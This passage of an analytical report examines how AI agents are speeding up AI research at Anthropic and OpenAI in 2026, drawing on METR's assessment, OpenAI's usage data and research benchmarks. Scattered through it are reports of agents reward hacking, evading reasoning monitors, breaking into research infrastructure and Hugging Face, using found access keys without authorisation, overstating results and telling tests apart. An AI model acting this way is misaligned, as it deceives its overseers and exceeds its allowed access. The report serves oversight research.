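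A model's reasoning can also mislead the monitor that reads it. Anthropic found that a new monitor of this kind would have missed the most serious of its four incidents, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the systems under attack as simulated. Khursheed and colleagues found that monitors caught a smaller share of hacks when the models had learned a constitution than when the hacks came from the original model. Training a model to follow rules may therefore make its remaining violations harder to detect.

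In a self-improvement loop, the model keeps changing, so a monitor that works on one version may not work on the next. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) gives a rough indication of how much this matters. The researchers gave coding tasks to checkpoints of two models from different stages of reward-hacking training. The tasks included subtle prompts that could lead the models to switch to a different software library, and the researchers measured how often a monitor reading the models' reasoning caught the switches.

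Detection fell from 75% to 25% by step 1,200 of training for OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model, but stayed between 88% and 94% throughout for GPT-OSS. The samples were small, and switching libraries is not reward hacking, so the OLMo result is only suggestive. A developer could check for the same problem by planting known hacks in the work of each new version and measuring how many the monitor finds.

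## Observations of AI systems used to do AI research

The largest self-improvement loop in operation is the AI industry, where people use each generation of models to help build the next. It is harder to study than a search that edits a single agent, because the staff, models and computing power all change at once. The evidence comes from records kept inside the companies and from tests in which agents attempt individual research tasks.

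### What the laboratories delegate

According to the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in its *Technical primer* of November 2026, agents at AI companies write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test ideas. People still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median member of the company's research staff made only modest use of coding agents at the start of the year. By mid-August, the median member used more than $600 worth of computation a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest-using tenth of staff each used more than $7,000 worth.

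Until June, the agents ran for less total time than the staff worked. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person worked. This figure measures running time rather than achievement, so eight hours spent on a hopeless approach count as much as eight hours spent fixing a serious fault.

OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, excluding tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July for both short and long tasks. But people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI believes it now has an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an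 automated researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI sorted the agents' output by stage of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. Every category has grown since, especially technical help and monitoring training runs. Researchers now post fewer questions in one of the company's main support channels, and one team has stopped holding office hours for people with broken experiments.

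High-level planning is still a minimal share of the agents' output. Agents may influence plans more than that share suggests, since a single paragraph of advice can redirect a month of work. But OpenAI reports that people still choose the priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

In July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In August, it restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments. Over the following week, in the training work OpenAI analysed, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but an increase for other models offset about 85% of the drop, leaving the total almost unchanged.

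### From more code to faster research

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company adds that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, argued that coding agents alone must have more than doubled the total output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming each line of code is as good and as concise as before. In one common economic model, research output is the geometric mean of the code that people produce and everything else they do. If code rises eightfold and everything else stays the same, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. If the new code is worth only three times the old amount, output rises by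 a factor of √3, or about 1.7. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the assumption about quality, which Anthropic's own caveat calls into question. Kwa presents the argument as a personal opinion that others at METR disagree with.

Research progress also may not speed up as much as researchers' productivity does. OpenAI points out that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. Computing power is another limit. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but the company's supply of computing power had also grown a great deal since 2025, so the record could have come from either more productive researchers or more computing power.

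In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a survey of Anthropic's employees provided little evidence about the risk from automated research. The sample was small, the questions were poorly framed and offered too few levels of answer, and Anthropic had counted a missing response as a "no".

People are often poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers estimated that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, although their tasks had taken 19% longer. Today's tools are far more capable, so the 19% slowdown is out of date, but the trial is still a reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed.

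### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR later tried to measure the acceleration caused by the models themselves. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR's staff did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

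The public part of the estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI created to put many benchmarks on one scale. In Epoch's index, every model has a capability, C, and every benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The index chooses these numbers so that the following formula fits the known results as closely as possible:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

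Suppose α is 1 and a model's capability rises from 2 to 3. On a benchmark of difficulty 3, its expected score rises from 27% to 50%. On an easy benchmark of difficulty −2, the score rises only from 98.2% to 99.3%, and a few faulty questions could hide the change. METR warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning its models already score close to the maximum.

METR compared how fast the index had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores grew 1.9 times as fast in the later period, which amounts to roughly two years of earlier progress in one year. The result varies with the method:

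| Estimate | Rate of progress compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR offers two possible reasons why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors.

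Any such ratio depends on the earlier rate as much as the recent one. If a company's index rose by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, progress is 1.9 times as fast. But if the earlier period was unusually slow and the normal rate was 14 points, the current rate is only about 1.4 times the normal one. METR lists an unusually slow baseline among the reasons the true acceleration might be lower than its estimate.

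The result also depends on which models are included. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's released models alone could be read as showing a single jump, when the company introduced Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. Adding the newer internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times and made that reading much less plausible.

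METR guesses that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. If progress has doubled and the causes simply add up, AI would account for an extra 0.8 times the old rate and everything else for 0.2, so without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times its old pace. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but it thinks that factors other than AI probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025.

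METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. Researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica, but Anthropic redacted the details of METR's findings about bottlenecks.

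### The evidence that Anthropic redacted

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, including key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and forecasts. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and explained that it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions freely and disclose that they depended on redacted evidence.

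Mowshowitz takes the redactions to mean that METR has a stronger case than it could publish. That may be true, but METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it. Readers can check the arithmetic on the benchmark scores, but they have to take the estimate of AI's share largely on trust.

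An earlier episode shows that wording can matter too. In the public version of an August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". However, Anthropic also wrote in the private version that its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low.

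The estimate matters because Anthropic uses this kind of evidence to decide how dangerous its models are. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### What OpenAI's index measures

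OpenAI tracks its own version of the Epoch index. Its second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) lists this index among the outputs of research, alongside lines of code changed and experiments run. Such an index measures task skill, because it summarises how well a model does on benchmarks.

The index therefore does not measure recursion. Suppose three companies each raise their index by 20 points in a year, one because people invented a better training method, one because its previous model invented that method, and one because it bought more computing power. The index would show the same rise for all three. Even if a rise came entirely from AI, it would take a swap test between an older and a newer model to show that the newer one was a better researcher.

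OpenAI also rates its models for the risk of AI self-improvement. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated Astra High and GPT-6.2 Sol below that level. The 2025 version of OpenAI's rating framework defined High as equivalent to giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, and reserved a separate level, Critical, for recursive self-improvement. Under those definitions, a model can be rated High because of how much it helps people, even if it cannot build its own successor.

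An independent measure, Vals AI's *Vals RSI Index*, is more directly relevant because it scores models on autonomous research into language models. It compares their results with those of published work, people and leading models. A high score shows that a model can do this research well, but doesn't show that the systems it produces would be better at it than the model itself. Vals AI considers it unclear when models will develop their successors without human involvement.

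AISI uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean the complete automation of AI research, with no human intervention. Gains can compound without that much autonomy. If each new model made human researchers faster than the previous model had, progress could keep accelerating while people still made the important decisions. METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report for leaving out of its argument the possibility that AI might greatly accelerate research before automating all of it.

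### Where research agents succeed and fail

The company-wide figures combine many kinds of work, and agents do some kinds much better than others. In October 2026, Jaffe and Sherburn published *TasteVal*, a test of how well models choose experiments. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, a model designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a fixed coding agent did the programming. Compared with the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient in its use of computing power for experiments. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

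Keeping the coding agent fixed makes this result more informative, because otherwise a model could have scored well by writing faster or more reliable code without being better at choosing what to test. Efficiency also matters in practice, because a laboratory with limited computing power can learn more from the same machines if it chooses its experiments well.

In the same month, Epoch AI reported a much weaker result on a different part of research. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed, which the models had not seen. Each model could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether they could have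 invented it.

Kirgis and colleagues found another weakness in July when they gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the required engineering, but the researchers who had done the original work rejected both results. Programming skill alone was therefore not enough to produce research that experts would accept.

These tasks differ in how much the agent had to add to the problem it received. In *TasteVal*, the model had to learn as much as possible from a limited number of experiments. Epoch AI's test also required the model to think of the right idea, which is a different skill from choosing a good test of it. The model could run experiments efficiently and still fail if none of them tried that idea.

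A clear score also helps, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Epoch AI's agents could measure whether their methods worked and still made little progress. In the projects that Kirgis and colleagues studied, the agents also had to convince experts that their evidence answered the question. No simple test suite can decide whether it does, so an agent has less to guide it while it works.

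The studies also used different standards of comparison. Epoch AI compared the models with a successful human method. Most research ideas fail, and a typical researcher given the same problem and budget might also have achieved only a small part of that method's gain. *TasteVal* compared its model with people who attempted the same tasks, which is a fairer test of whether a model is better than an expert. The models also differed in age. If experimental efficiency doubles every three months, a gap of a few months between models could account for a large difference in their results.

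Epoch AI found that both models' write-ups overstated their results, which would be a problem even if the agents had been more inventive. A human reader can ask for the data, but a self-improvement loop that relied on the agents' own reports could keep a method that barely worked. Such gains would resemble the false ones that researchers found in code optimisation, except that a misleading report could produce them even if the tests were sound.

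### When agents are told to improve a model

*PostTrainBench*, which Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues published in 2026, gives an agent an explicit self-improvement objective. The agent receives a small base model, which has learned to predict text but not to follow instructions, and must raise the model's score on a given benchmark. It has ten hours, one graphics processor and web access, and can choose what data to collect and how to train the model.

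In the original study, the models that the best agent trained scored 23.2% on average, compared with 51.1% for the versions of the same models that their developers had trained to follow instructions. On a test of using software tools, however, an agent trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to a score of 89%, while the official version scored 67%. The developers had to make a model useful for many purposes, whereas the agent could devote all its effort to one test. Its success is therefore evidence of skill at improving a chosen score, but does not show that it made a better model overall.

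Some agents gamed the benchmark by training on the test questions or by downloading and submitting a model that someone else had already trained. Some also found access keys for other AI services and used them without authorisation to generate training data. Training on the test questions is plain reward hacking. Submitting someone else's model is different because the model may really be good, so new test questions would not expose the problem. The score then doesn't reflect the agent's ability to improve a model, which the benchmark was meant to measure.

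Anthropic got stronger results with agents that did alignment research, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend. In a 2026 study, its automated alignment researchers outperformed 28 experienced human researchers at correcting failures that benchmarks could measure, which makes it less likely that the problems were easy. The agents' methods also worked on tests that had not been used to develop them, so it is less likely that the agents had only fitted their methods to the original benchmark.

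This is good evidence that agents can produce improvements that carry over to new tests of the same failures. But people had already identified those failures and found ways to measure them. Much alignment research consists of working out what could go wrong before a benchmark exists, and the comparison does not cover that work.

An agent's interest in its score can also make it harder to oversee. OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and METR's August 2026 investigation found that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how they were being scored. According to METR's *Notes*, recent models are also increasingly able to tell alignment tests from capability tests, so good behaviour in such tests is weaker evidence of how they will behave elsewhere.

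### Missing comparisons and interested sources

The effect of AI agents on a laboratory's progress is hard to isolate because there is no identical laboratory working without them to compare against. Anthropic's progress since October 2025 reflects better models, but also new staff, new ideas and decisions about which projects to fund. METR could examine some of these factors and ask employees about others, but it could not observe what the same people would have achieved in the same year with 2024 tools.

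A laboratory could narrow this gap by randomly assigning research tasks either to teams using its latest model or to teams using an older one, and giving both the same computing budget. The results would show how much the newer model helps with those tasks, although running the experiment on the laboratory's most important projects would be expensive. The experiment would also have to last long enough to include failed ideas and later repairs, since a team can finish quickly by leaving problems for others.

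METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how closely progress on benchmarks of such tasks tracks capability in the wider world. Benchmark gains may also not reflect progress on safety, since a company could improve its models twice as fast on programming and mathematics while making little progress on detecting harmful behaviour. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

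Anthropic and OpenAI, the main sources, also sell the agents whose usefulness they describe, and evidence of rapid progress can attract customers and investors. But a company whose safety policy imposes stricter requirements once research accelerates enough also has a reason to prefer lower estimates of that acceleration. Both companies choose which internal figures to publish, and outsiders cannot see the rest.

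METR took no payment from Anthropic but used the company's models for free, mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledges that criticising a company's redactions could affect its future access to companies. These disclosures help readers judge the assessment, but they don't replace the missing data. Another evaluator with access to the same records could check how much METR's estimate of AI's share depends on its own judgement.
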